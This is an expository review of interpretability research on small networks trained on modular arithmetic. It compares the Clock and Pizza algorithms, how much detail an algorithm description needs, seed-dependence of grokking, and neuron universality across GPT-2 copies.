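McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks follow a single procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, many of whom also worked on that paper, add that the two kinds of network have nearly the same internal geometry. Both teams trained the two types of transformer that Zhong and colleagues had compared, and also examined networks that Zhong's group had released. The dispute is partly about what happens inside these networks and partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should contain.

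### Approximate cosets

The proposed common procedure is a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. For 8 + 6, the remainders after division by 3 are 2 and 0, which add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The remainders after division by 4 are 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the answer is 2. Each list is a coset, so its numbers share a point on a suitable circle.

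With modulus 12 and frequency 4, the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 are all at 240° on the circle. With frequency 5, no two numbers share a point, but every number has close neighbours. Consecutive numbers are 150° apart, so numbers that differ by 5 are 750° apart, which is equivalent to 30°. The neighbours of 2 are therefore 7 and 9. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours such as 9, 2, 7 an approximate coset. At frequency 1, the corresponding run is 1, 2, 3, and the two runs share only the number 2.

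In a network, each frequency scores every possible answer rather than listing candidates. The score falls with the answer's distance from the correct one on that frequency's circle, and the network adds up the scores. This identifies the correct answer, as comparing lists would, because only the correct answer ranks at the top on every circle. McCracken and colleagues call the procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It requires a number of random frequencies proportional to log n and, for each frequency, a set of neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer.

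This template doesn't specify how the neurons find the right approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a web of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features, but they treat the difference as a matter of implementation.

Their main evidence comes from the neurons in the first hidden layer. If x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b at a given frequency, the input to a neuron's ReLU is close to

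cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ)

where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of learning rates and weight decays. In plain networks, such waves were enough in all layers, up to four. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b.

The released Pizza network fits the template too. One group of its neurons has frequency 15. A neuron in this group that responds strongly to a number a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4, which are next to a on the circle because 4 × 15 = 60, one more than the modulus of 59.

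The approximate cosets add little to the finding that neurons compute waves. A wave is positive along one stretch of its circle, and any such stretch is a run of neighbours. The proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets (Theorem 4.4) therefore works for every wave, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. The template rules out some methods, such as memorizing the table of sums, but we can't use it to determine whether Clock and Pizza differ, because both use waves.

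A further check has a similar limitation. In a plain network, McCracken and colleagues increased both inputs by 2 and found that the scores from each frequency shifted by about 4 places. But the Clock and Pizza formulas both give this shift, because they differ only in a factor that depends on a − b, and increasing both inputs equally leaves a − b unchanged.

McCracken and colleagues also tried to explain why Zhong and colleagues had found networks without clear circles. They plotted pairs of principal components of an embedding against each other. Two components with the same frequency gave a circle, and two with different frequencies gave a looping curve. The mismatched frequencies explain the curves in the original plots, but not why so many networks failed the circularity test. That test scores each component separately, so a network passes if every component has a single frequency, whichever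 components we plot together.

Cosets also appear in networks trained on tasks other than modular addition. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, reports exact and approximate cosets in plain networks that learned to combine the symmetries of regular polygons, and Stander's team found coset circuits for permutations. These results suggest that cosets are a useful way to describe what networks learn on many group tasks, but networks that fit this description may still differ in their finer steps.

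### Discs and toruses

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at how the two phases of each neuron are related. Expanding the formula for a neuron's input gives

cos φ cos x − sin φ sin x + cos ψ cos y − sin ψ sin y

Every neuron at this frequency therefore mixes the same four numbers: cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y. As a and b vary, these numbers trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each input. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the expression becomes

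cos φ (cos x + cos y) − sin φ (sin x + sin y)

The neurons now mix only two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. These points fill a disc instead of a torus. The first layer forms a disc if the phases match perfectly and a torus otherwise (Theorem 4.1). The disc is a flattened torus, because adding the torus's four coordinates in pairs gives the disc's two.

Real networks can fall between these cases. If a neuron's phases differ by δ, sin²(δ/2) of the variance in its input lies outside the disc. With unrelated phases, this fraction averages one half, which spreads the variance evenly over four directions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this even spread in a plain network that joins its inputs into one list, where four principal components each explained about 25% of the variance. In a plain network that adds its inputs, and in the released Pizza transformer,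 two components explained more than 99%.

Two components also explained more than 99% of the variance in the group of neurons that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined in the released Clock transformer. These neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together, so each neuron's phases were nearly equal. The formula above gives a typical difference of less than about 12°. The researchers conclude that the Clock representation, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't arise in practice.

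The disc is good evidence against one version of the Clock account, in which attention finishes adding the angles before the hidden neurons receive any input, because the points would then lie on a circle at angle x + y. However, Nanda and colleagues had described attention and the hidden neurons as sharing the multiplication, which the disc doesn't rule out.

The disc alone also doesn't easily explain the Clock network's behaviour. Doubling the input to a ReLU neuron without a bias doubles its output, so a layer of such neurons that reads only from the disc gives weak outputs when the midpoint is close to the centre. The Pizza algorithm has this weakness. But when Zhong and colleagues reduced their Clock network, presumably the same one, to a single circle, its accuracy didn't depend on a − b. Something outside the disc, or the biases, must help the network with pairs whose midpoint is close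 to the centre.

Attention is a likely source. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also carry a wave in a + b. These waves could matter a great deal even if they account for less than 1% of the variance, because they are needed for only a few pairs and many other inputs contribute to the variance. Similarly, in the network that Yip and colleagues examined, a weak second wave in each neuron compensated on the pairs that the main wave handled badly.

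In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues write that both architectures have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in the later layers and logits. They take this as evidence of a single mechanism, but two networks could contain both parts in different proportions and so behave differently.

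### Comparing many networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks of four architectures to find out how typical the released networks are. Two appendices say they trained 703 of each architecture, while the main text gives 703 as the total. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs (a, b) that made it respond most strongly and the centre of its response over all pairs. If a neuron's phases match, both points lie on the diagonal where a = b.

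They then compared the architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when the two are identical.

| Architectures compared | Strongest response | Centre of response |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Plain network that adds inputs, and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Plain network that adds inputs, and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
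| Ordinary attention, and plain network that joins inputs | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention, and plain network that joins inputs | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| The two plain networks | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The two types of attention are much closer to each other than to either plain network. (The caption to a plot of the same distributions gives slightly smaller distances between them, 0.0237 and 0.0181.)

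All the differences in the table are statistically significant, so the distributions for constant and ordinary attention are not identical. This alone says little, because each comparison used 20,000 points from each architecture and could detect very small differences. The sizes of the distances are more informative, but they depend on what is being compared:

- Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured how far each neuron's centre of response was from the diagonal. By this measure, the two types of attention were again close, at 0.052. But the plain network that adds its inputs was further from both transformers (0.77 and 0.75) than the one that joins them was (0.70 and 0.64). This weakens their claim that the plain network that adds its inputs is nearly the same as the transformers.
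- For gradient symmetricity, one of the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed to tell Clock from Pizza, the distance between the two types of attention was 0.775. For the other measure, distance irrelevance, it was 0.208. Individual networks overlap, but their distributions still differ clearly in how a logit responds to changes in the two inputs.

The training settings also complicate the comparison. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained the ordinary-attention networks with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the constant-attention ones, so the two groups differed in more than attention. They also used far weaker weight decay and smaller batches than Zhong and colleagues. The close match between the two types of attention may therefore depend on the settings. The disc in the released Clock network is stronger evidence because that network came from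 the original study, but it is a single example.

### What topology leaves out

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each model. They computed Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has Betti numbers 1, 0, 0; a circle has 1, 1, 0; and a torus has 1, 2, 1.

In the first layer, both types of transformer and the plain network that adds its inputs mostly formed discs, while the plain network that joins its inputs formed a torus. Networks that began with a disc then formed either another disc or a circle, and the others went directly to a circle. The two types of attention gave nearly the same results at every depth, although ordinary attention produced fewer discs in the later layers.

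Betti numbers ignore sizes and distances, including the one that separates the two formulas. In an exact Clock, the contribution of one frequency to the logits lies on a thin circle. In an exact Pizza, its distance from the centre falls almost to zero for nearly opposite inputs. The points therefore form a wide ring with a tiny hole, and a wide ring has the same Betti numbers as a thin circle. (The software often misses small holes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked some of the discs it had reported in the logits by hand, and all were due to this problem.)

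They conclude that all four architectures compute the same map, which takes the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers:

(cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y) → (cos(x + y), sin(x + y))

In their view, the architectures differ only in how they divide this map into intermediate steps. But any network that places its inputs on circles and produces the correct point on a circle of answers computes this map, whatever its intermediate steps. At this level, saying that two networks share an algorithm means little more than that both use circles and give correct answers.

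### How much detail belongs in an algorithm?

Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two depends on how detailed a description we call an "algorithm". It should be more detailed than a list of the network's answers, which are the same for every network that adds correctly, but less detailed than the exact weights, which differ between any two runs.

David Marr's three levels of analysis may help answer this question. The computational level covers what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers how a physical system carries out those steps. Clock and Pizza match at the computational level. McCracken and colleagues also place the solution that Clock and Pizza share at that level, even though they call it an abstract algorithm. On this reading, their result is compatible with Clock and Pizza being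 two different algorithms at the algorithmic level.

Marr's three levels don't specify where the middle one, the algorithm, begins and ends. "Use circles", "average two points on each circle" and "use these 512 neurons to double the angle" all describe steps, in increasing detail.

Philosophers of mind have had a similar debate about multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can have the same higher-level property. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that humans and octopuses could both be in pain despite having very different nervous systems. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as economics, whose laws about money apply to both coins and cheques. On this view, a coarse description can be right if it supports generalizations that a finer one would miss. The logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies is such a generalization, since McCracken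 and colleagues found it in both types of transformer.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, set stricter conditions for a difference to count. Two things must do the same job, and the difference between them must be part of how they do it and go beyond the ordinary variation between individuals. In Shapiro's example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't count as different realizations, but a corkscrew with a single lever and one with two winged levers do, because they pull the cork in different ways.

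Two Clock networks with different key frequencies are more like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. For a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers turns any frequency into any other, and the steps stay the same. But multiplying coordinates and averaging points are different ways of adding angles, so an exact Clock and an exact Pizza meet the condition that they differ in how they work. The condition about ordinary variation is harder for trained networks to meet, and the overlap that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found is most relevant here. If networks with the same type of attention vary as much as networks with different types, "Clock" and "Pizza" may be better names for the ends of a range than for two separate kinds.

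An apparent difference between algorithms can sometimes be removed without losing any detail. Earlier researchers had found all frequencies in networks that learned modular multiplication, which suggested a different algorithm from the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) traces this to the order of the numbers. In the usual order, none of the transformer's 512 neurons had more than 85% of its strength at one frequency. After reordering the numbers by exponent, 496 did. This reordering is reversible, so it loses no information about the network. Describing Clock and Pizza as one approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem isn't reversible, because it drops the factor that depends on a − b. The paper cites both sides of the dispute over addition without choosing between them.

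### More than one explanation for one network

The usual standards for a mechanistic explanation don't guarantee a unique one, even for a single network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) studied networks trained on logical functions such as XOR, in a setting small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. If both a Clock and a Pizza explanation fit a network by these standards, we need further evidence to choose between them.

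*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if and only if their implementations are, where an interpretation's implementations are all the weight settings that fit it. The result still depends on how detailed the interpretations are, because a coarser interpretation fits more weight settings. "Adds angles on circles" fits both Clock and Pizza networks, whereas each of the exact formulas fits far fewer weight settings.

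Even a precise measurement can involve a choice of this kind. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest group of components that carries the information a network needs for a task. They replaced a group's activity with its activity on a different input, and counted the group as sufficient if the output changed to match that input often enough.

Thirty recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, were all always right on the same task, but ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. For five language models that differed only in their seed, whether the circuits were the same size depended on the threshold. All five needed two attention heads (parallel units of the attention stage) at one threshold, but some needed three when it rose to 95%.

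### A working test

We can choose a level of description by what it lets us predict. By this standard, two networks share an algorithm if a single description predicts how each responds to interventions and where each fails. The description may include quantities that differ between networks, such as the key frequencies, as long as we can measure them in each network before making the predictions.

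Interventions are necessary because behaviour alone may not distinguish two mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues built a recurrent network and a chain without feedback that give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay, so no number of trials at that delay can tell them apart from outputs alone. Recording a single unit inside the network distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

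Two Clock networks with different key frequencies pass this test. Once we know the frequencies and their strengths, we can use the Clock formula to predict which wrong answers will score highest and how much removing a frequency will shrink the correct answer's lead over them.

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem correctly predicts that a Clock and a Pizza both need several frequencies and get worse when we remove circles. But McCracken and colleagues estimate the gap between right and wrong answers by adding up cosines of equal strength, which is the Clock formula. That formula gives the same gap for every pair of inputs, which is wrong for a Pizza.

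We can see how wrong by using the frequencies of the three main circles in the original Pizza network (3, 17 and 44, modulo 59) with every wave at strength 1:

| Inputs | Gap in an exact Clock | Gap in an exact Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| a = b | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| a and b differ by 2 | 1.06 | 0.14 |

When the inputs differ by 2, they are almost opposite each other at frequency 44 and fairly far apart at frequency 17, so only frequency 3 contributes strongly. A disturbance that reduced the gap by 0.2 would leave all of the Clock's answers correct but could make the Pizza wrong for these pairs. Zhong and colleagues' single-circle experiments showed the same contrast in trained networks, where only the Pizza failed at particular values of a − b.

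By this test, exact Clocks and exact Pizzas are different algorithms at the level of detail needed to predict their failures. A shared description that also included the phases φ and ψ would correctly predict that plain networks depend strongly on a − b if they add their inputs and hardly at all if they join them. We could then treat these networks as one family with an adjustable phase difference, much as we treat Clock networks with different frequencies.

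The released Clock transformer fits this family less easily. Its correct logits depend far less on a − b than the Pizza network's do, even though its nearly matching phases would lead us to expect a Pizza-like weakness. Zhong and colleagues reported a distance irrelevance of 0.85 for their Clock network, which means that differences in a − b can account for at most 28% of the variance in its correct logits. For their Pizza network, they reported 0.17, which corresponds to about 97%. A description that covers both transformers must therefore include attention's contribution as well as the phases.

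To measure attention's contribution directly, researchers could train transformers at both attention rates with otherwise identical settings, reduce each one to a single circle, and then replace its attention weights with constants. If the networks with ordinary attention failed on nearly opposite inputs only after the replacement, that would show that attention had protected them. If they didn't fail before or after it, the biases or other waves in the hidden layer would be the more likely explanation. If they failed even before the replacement, as the constant-attention networks do, there would be little reason to call theirs a separate algorithm.

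## When does the seed decide the kind of solution?

Clock and Pizza networks both learn to add. Under some settings, however, only some runs learn to add, while others that differ only in their seed memorize the training examples and fail on examples they haven't seen. In these settings, the seed determines whether the network learns a general method, which is a much coarser property than its key frequencies.

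### A model small enough to train hundreds of times

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measured how often this happens in a two-layer transformer with only 11,856 weights. Its embedding has 16 numbers per input, compared with 128 in Nanda's transformer. The model's developers had trained it on too little web text to make it useful. Ootani then trained it on arithmetic written as text, with moduli of 10 or less so that every answer is a single digit. Most conditions have ten seeds. A run counts as grokking if its accuracy on unseen examples ever reaches 70%.

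Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so those weights can't cause the differences between runs. The seed only affects which examples the model trains on and in what order.

One task was to compute a × b + c × d modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs. The outcome depended on coverage, the share of those inputs that the model trained on:

| Coverage | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|
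| about 8% | 0 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 5 |
| 20% | 4 of 10 |
| 30% | 10 of 10 |

The seed made a difference only at around 20% coverage. With modulus 8 instead of 10, all ten runs grokked at that coverage. Changing the calculation to (a + b) × (c + d) had little effect, with 3 of 10 runs grokking at 20% and 9 of 10 at 30%. Ootani concludes that the number of possible answers matters more than the structure of the calculation. This rule has exceptions near the boundary, such as a × b + c at 30% coverage, where no run grokked with modulus 5 but all ten did with modulus 6.

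Splitting a task into parts can turn failure in every run into success in every run. A single model trained on 160 examples of a × b + c × d never grokked, even when it also learned to write out the intermediate results. When Ootani instead trained one model on 80 multiplication examples and another on 80 addition examples, the pair succeeded in all ten runs at a weight decay of 0.1. The 160 examples cover 1.6% of the full task, while 80 examples cover 80% of either part. Some of these pairs succeeded largely by memorizing the smaller multiplication and addition tables, so their success isn't always evidence of a general method.

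Weight decay also changed how often runs grokked. For a + b modulo 10 at 80% coverage, 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. (The paper gives ten seeds for each value, which can't produce 27%, but that figure fits the 300 runs described below.) At 1.0, the average best accuracy was 2%, so the decay had stopped the model from learning anything useful.

### Rounding errors

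Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training a network involves many such sums, and when a processor divides them among threads that run in parallel, it adds the numbers in a different order.

Ootani trained the model on a + b modulo 10 from 300 seeds, once with one thread and once with four. Both runs in each pair had the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order. In 49 pairs, or about a sixth, one run grokked and the other didn't. With seed 132, for example, the best accuracy was 25% with one thread and 100% with four. The total number of successes changed little, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four, because 28 seeds grokked only with four threads and 21 only with one. The underlying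 success rates probably differ by no more than about seven percentage points.

A second test ran the same 100 seeds on a CPU and a GPU, with a weight decay of 0.1. The outcome changed for 19 seeds, but the number of successes went from 86 to 85.

The seed still carries some information about the outcome. Of the runs that grokked with one thread, 72% also grokked with four, compared with 12% of those that failed with one thread. If rounding had redrawn every outcome at random, about 115 of the 300 pairs would have differed, but only 49 did. In the second test, random redrawing would have given about 25 changes, not far above the 19 observed. Some changes are smaller than the one for seed 132, because a run only has to cross the 70% cutoff to count as changed. With cutoffs between 60% and 80%, the number of changes ranged from 45 to 62 in the first test and from 8 to 23 in the second.

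In preliminary runs, extra threads and the graphics processor each seemed to suppress grokking, but both effects disappeared when Ootani compared many seeds in pairs.

### What did the successful runs learn?

Ootani also looked in the embeddings for the circle that Nanda and colleagues had found. Among 42 models for each of the moduli 7 and 10, the embeddings didn't form clean circles, and how strongly they concentrated on one frequency had almost no relation to whether the model generalized. Successful models had more periodic outputs, but nearly any model that answers a periodic task correctly would. The circles may be missing because the embedding is so small, or because the model started from pretrained weights. The seed affected whether these models generalized, but we don't know which algorithm the successful ones used.

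A failed run can also share a feature with successful ones. In *The Order Is The Message*, one way of ordering the examples made frequency 101 the strongest in the embedding for all six seeds, though each seed trained on a different set of pairs. Five runs generalized within 700 passes through the data, while the sixth stalled at 20% to 25% accuracy. This reverses the usual pattern in modular addition, where runs consistently succeed but learn different frequencies. To generalize, the rest of the network must therefore also learn to use the frequency in the embedding.

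### Failed runs and slow runs

The sixth run might have generalized later. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how long networks take, using 384 combinations of settings. The networks had a trainable embedding and two hidden layers, and learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Training diverged in 28 runs, and 297 of the other 356 reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs within 150,000 steps. For those, this formula explained 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time:

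T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

Here H is the width, D the share of pairs used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling D makes grokking about four times as fast, while doubling H makes it only 1.2 times as fast.

Each combination had only one seed, so Kataria retrained ten of them from five seeds each. For the median combination, the standard deviation of grokking time across seeds was 8% of the mean. A version of the formula with interactions was typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 when predicting grokking times for settings left out of the fit. So the seed accounts for only a small part of the error, and a better formula could predict the time much more closely.

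Kataria reports a maximum variation of 18%, near the boundary where some runs fail to grok within the step limit. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the ten combinations in the paper's table has the settings given for the 18% case. In one combination in the table with the strongest weight decay, 3, the variation was 68% and one of the five runs didn't grok. This might reflect a second boundary, where weight decay becomes too strong, as it did for Ootani at 1.0.

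Kataria also conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1.0, memorization is stable and prevents generalization no matter how long training lasts. But many of the runs at 0.1 did grok. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) supports a more gradual effect. Across six levels of weight decay, the time networks spent memorizing before they generalized grew as weight decay (λ) fell, roughly in proportion to λ^(−1.23), so cutting weight decay to a tenth would make the wait about 17 times as long. All three runs failed to generalize only when there was no weight decay. A run at low weight decay that seems only to memorize may therefore have been stopped before it could generalize.

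Chance could influence the wait in another way. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately placed a small network in a state where it had learned only one of two features. To learn the second, it had to cross a barrier where the loss is higher, helped by the noise from training on small batches. The average time τ to cross fitted a law that chemists use for reaction rates:

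ln τ = constant + C × B/η

B is the batch size, and C depends on the height of the barrier. The experiment varied only the learning rate. The law describes the average waiting time. In the standard theory of such escapes, individual waiting times are exponentially distributed, so their standard deviation equals their mean.

Noise-driven escape could cause differences between seeds, but it is probably not the main cause in ordinary grokking experiments. The 8% variation that Kataria found is far too small for such a process, and those networks used all their training pairs at every step, which removes batch noise. When Ersoy and Wiesner started their network from random weights, it wasn't trapped and finished in about ten passes through the data.

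### A race between two solutions

Small differences between runs can also grow into different solutions if the network learns two solutions at once. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a one-layer transformer that is given a list of items, each labelled +1 or −1, and must label a final item that also appears in the list. It can copy the label from the list, which also works for new items, or memorize the labels of all K items in its training data. Networks memorized when K was far below about 10,000, copied when K was far above it, and could do either when K was near it.

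In their theory, attention learns to copy while the hidden layers memorize. Copying makes little progress at first and then takes off after a time of about

t = N √(2π) e^(−β₀)

where N is the length of the list and β₀ measures how strongly attention links identical items at the start. For N = 100, a network with β₀ = 0.2 takes off at t = 205, and one with β₀ = −0.2 at t = 306. Meanwhile, memorization lowers the loss, which weakens the gradient that drives copying. If the hidden layers effectively finish memorizing at t = 250, the first network learns to copy and the second never does.

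Memorization time grows roughly as K^0.7, where K is the number of items. The second network therefore needs about 1.8 times as many items as the first before it learns to copy instead of memorize. When K is between the two networks' thresholds, the starting weights determine which solution a network learns. Outside that range, both networks learn the same solution.

Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the boundary. As the theory predicts, most either learned to copy fairly early or never did. The theory also predicts that the critical number of items grows as N^1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. These equations don't apply directly to grokking, where memorization comes first and weight decay later undermines it.

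### Two peaks

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between success and failure in long addition. They trained transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on adding 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. Models with one layer failed at any width, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Once the models were deep and wide enough, a second peak, well separated from the failures, appeared abruptly in the distribution of accuracies.

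As models get larger, the share of successful runs grows gradually, but the most common result switches abruptly from failure to success once successes outnumber failures. This switch happens at a larger size than the smallest one at which a run can succeed. Someone who trains only one model at each size may therefore see a sudden new ability and overestimate the size it requires. The share of successful runs can also fall as size increases. In a counting task, this lowered average accuracy over some range of sizes, even though the average among successful runs kept improving.

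A strict measure such as "every digit correct" can create an artificial gap between success and failure, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss, which changes smoothly. They still found two peaks.

For a larger model, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it from 80 seeds on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options:

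| Share of MMLU in the training data | Result over 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| above 20% | all around 25% or higher |

Guessing gives 25%, so the runs near zero hadn't learned to answer in the required format. The seed mostly affected whether a model learned the format, and had much less effect on what it knew. A model three times as large learned the format from every seed with 10% MMLU. But these runs shared most of their starting weights, so fully independent runs may differ more.

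More capacity doesn't always make the runs more similar. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two different grammatical rules. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With three layers, accuracy across runs had a single peak around 70%. With six layers, most runs followed the correct rule every time, but some consistently followed the wrong one.

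In all these tasks, the seed matters most at settings between those where almost every run fails and those where almost every run succeeds. This follows partly from arithmetic, since the outcome has 1 bit of entropy when half of the runs succeed, but only 0.47 bits when 90% succeed and 0.08 bits when 99% do. The experiments also show that this middle range can be wide, and that the success rate within it can stay steady even when many individual outcomes change.

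### Basins with holes

The shape of the basins of attraction determines whether measuring the starting weights more precisely would help us predict a single run near a boundary. A basin is the set of all starting points from which training reaches the same destination. In the earlier one-weight example with the loss (w² − 9)², positive starting weights lead to 3 and negative ones to −3, so the two basins meet at a single point, 0.

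Suppose we know the starting weight only to within ε. Our prediction is then uncertain only for starts within ε of 0, and measuring ten times as precisely makes uncertain cases ten times rarer. In general, let f(ε) be the chance that two starts about ε apart lead to different destinations. For small ε it often follows a power law:

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The uncertainty exponent φ measures how much extra precision helps. In the one-weight example, φ is 1.

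In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) found an exponent of only 0.08 in a network with two hidden neurons and four weights, trained at a very high learning rate. The two neurons could become identical, become exact opposites, or grow without limit. With this exponent, measuring the starting weights ten times as precisely makes uncertain cases only 17% rarer, and halving their number takes nearly 6,000 times the precision.

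This happens because the basins are riddled with holes. No matter how close we look around a start that leads to one destination, some starts lead elsewhere. In this network, the weights move chaotically once the two neurons are nearly identical, and at scattered points a tiny difference between the neurons grows and sends the network towards another destination. Because the motion is chaotic, starts that lead to these points are spread throughout the basin.

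Ly and Gong looked for the same signs in larger networks. Their main example was an image classifier with 12,036 weights, trained on handwritten digits with half the labels deliberately wrong. They told destinations apart by which neurons in the last hidden layer shrank to zero, and found 1,772 destinations on a single map of starting points. The exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude. Even when two starts differed only in the last binary digits of their weights, the destinations differed in about 48% of cases. On an ordinary processor, exactly the same start always gave the same result, but knowing the start only approximately was of little use in predicting it.

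These basins don't separate memorizing from generalizing. Apart from some networks whose weights all shrank towards zero, the classifiers averaged 97.6% test accuracy, and two networks from nearly identical starts disagreed on only about 2.9% of images. Lower learning rates made the outcomes reproducible, but the networks trained less well. A coarser property, such as a neuron's frequency, may still be predictable.

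Ootani's rounding experiments suggest that the boundary between grokking and failure is also finely structured in places. We can't estimate the exponent from them, because that requires disturbances of several controlled sizes. If the share of changed outcomes stayed near a sixth as the disturbance shrank, measuring the start more precisely would hardly help, and the success rate would be the most useful thing to predict.

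### What kind of law is this?

A statement such as "90% of runs grok at this weight decay" describes a regular pattern, but the pattern depends on settings someone happened to choose. Philosophers of biology have long debated whether generalizations like this are laws.

The philosopher John Beatty (1995) argued that biology has no laws of its own. According to his evolutionary contingency thesis, a generalization about living things either follows from mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been different, even from the same starting point and under the same selection pressures. Similarly, training runs with the same settings can produce a network that generalizes or one that memorizes. The growth equations for frequencies would be mathematical generalizations in Beatty's scheme, and the success rates would be contingent ones.

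Sober (1997) agreed that evolution has no empirical laws but disputed the reasoning. As Wright (2013) summarizes his reply, we can put the contingent background into the "if" part of a larger statement, and that whole statement is the law. For a neural network, the "if" part could list the task, the settings, the starting weights, the data order and even the order of additions. The resulting statement would be exact but cover only one run. Leaving out the random factors gives a probabilistic statement about many runs. *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them* defends such statistical laws against Beatty.

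A law can also hold for things that exist only by accident. *Laws of biological design* (2010) gives the example of spherical viruses. Their shells consist of 60T subunits, where T can take only certain whole-number values. Evolution need not have produced such viruses, but any that exist must fit this formula. Similarly, training need not produce an exact Clock network, but if it does, the Clock formula gives the gap between right and wrong answers from the key frequencies and their strengths.

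Woodward suggests in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that it is more useful to ask how invariant a generalization is than whether it is a law. A generalization can explain things if it would continue to hold under a relevant range of changes, and this invariance comes in degrees. The success rates Ootani measured did not detectably change with thread count or processor, but they did change with weight decay. The effect of data on grokking time holds under a wider range of changes. Kataria found exponents of −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division across a wide range of settings, but only in plain networks, and nobody has yet measured the exponent in transformers.

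A property can therefore be consistent across seeds at the chosen settings but vary between seeds after a small change, as grokking did in Ootani's experiments when coverage fell from 30% to 20%. To find out how far a result extends, researchers need to vary the settings as well as the seed.

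## Does the same division appear in language and vision models?

Although researchers have written out the full algorithm for modular addition, nobody has done so for a large language or image model. To find what such models share across seeds, researchers either look for matching parts, such as neurons, features or attention heads, or compare overall patterns of internal activity. Fine details recur less often than coarse ones, but the results also depend heavily on what a study counts as a match.

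### Individual neurons

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues searched for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium, a small language model, that differed only in their seed. They ran all five copies on the same 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

Each copy has 98,304 neurons, so a neuron's best match can look fairly good by chance. To correct for this, the researchers also compared each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer and subtracted the best correlation from that comparison. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, passed. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

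The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, so the exact percentages mean little. But the universal neurons generally had similarly close matches in all the copies, not just one. For each neuron, the best correlation in the most similar copy was only 0.105 higher, on average, than the best correlation in the least similar copy.

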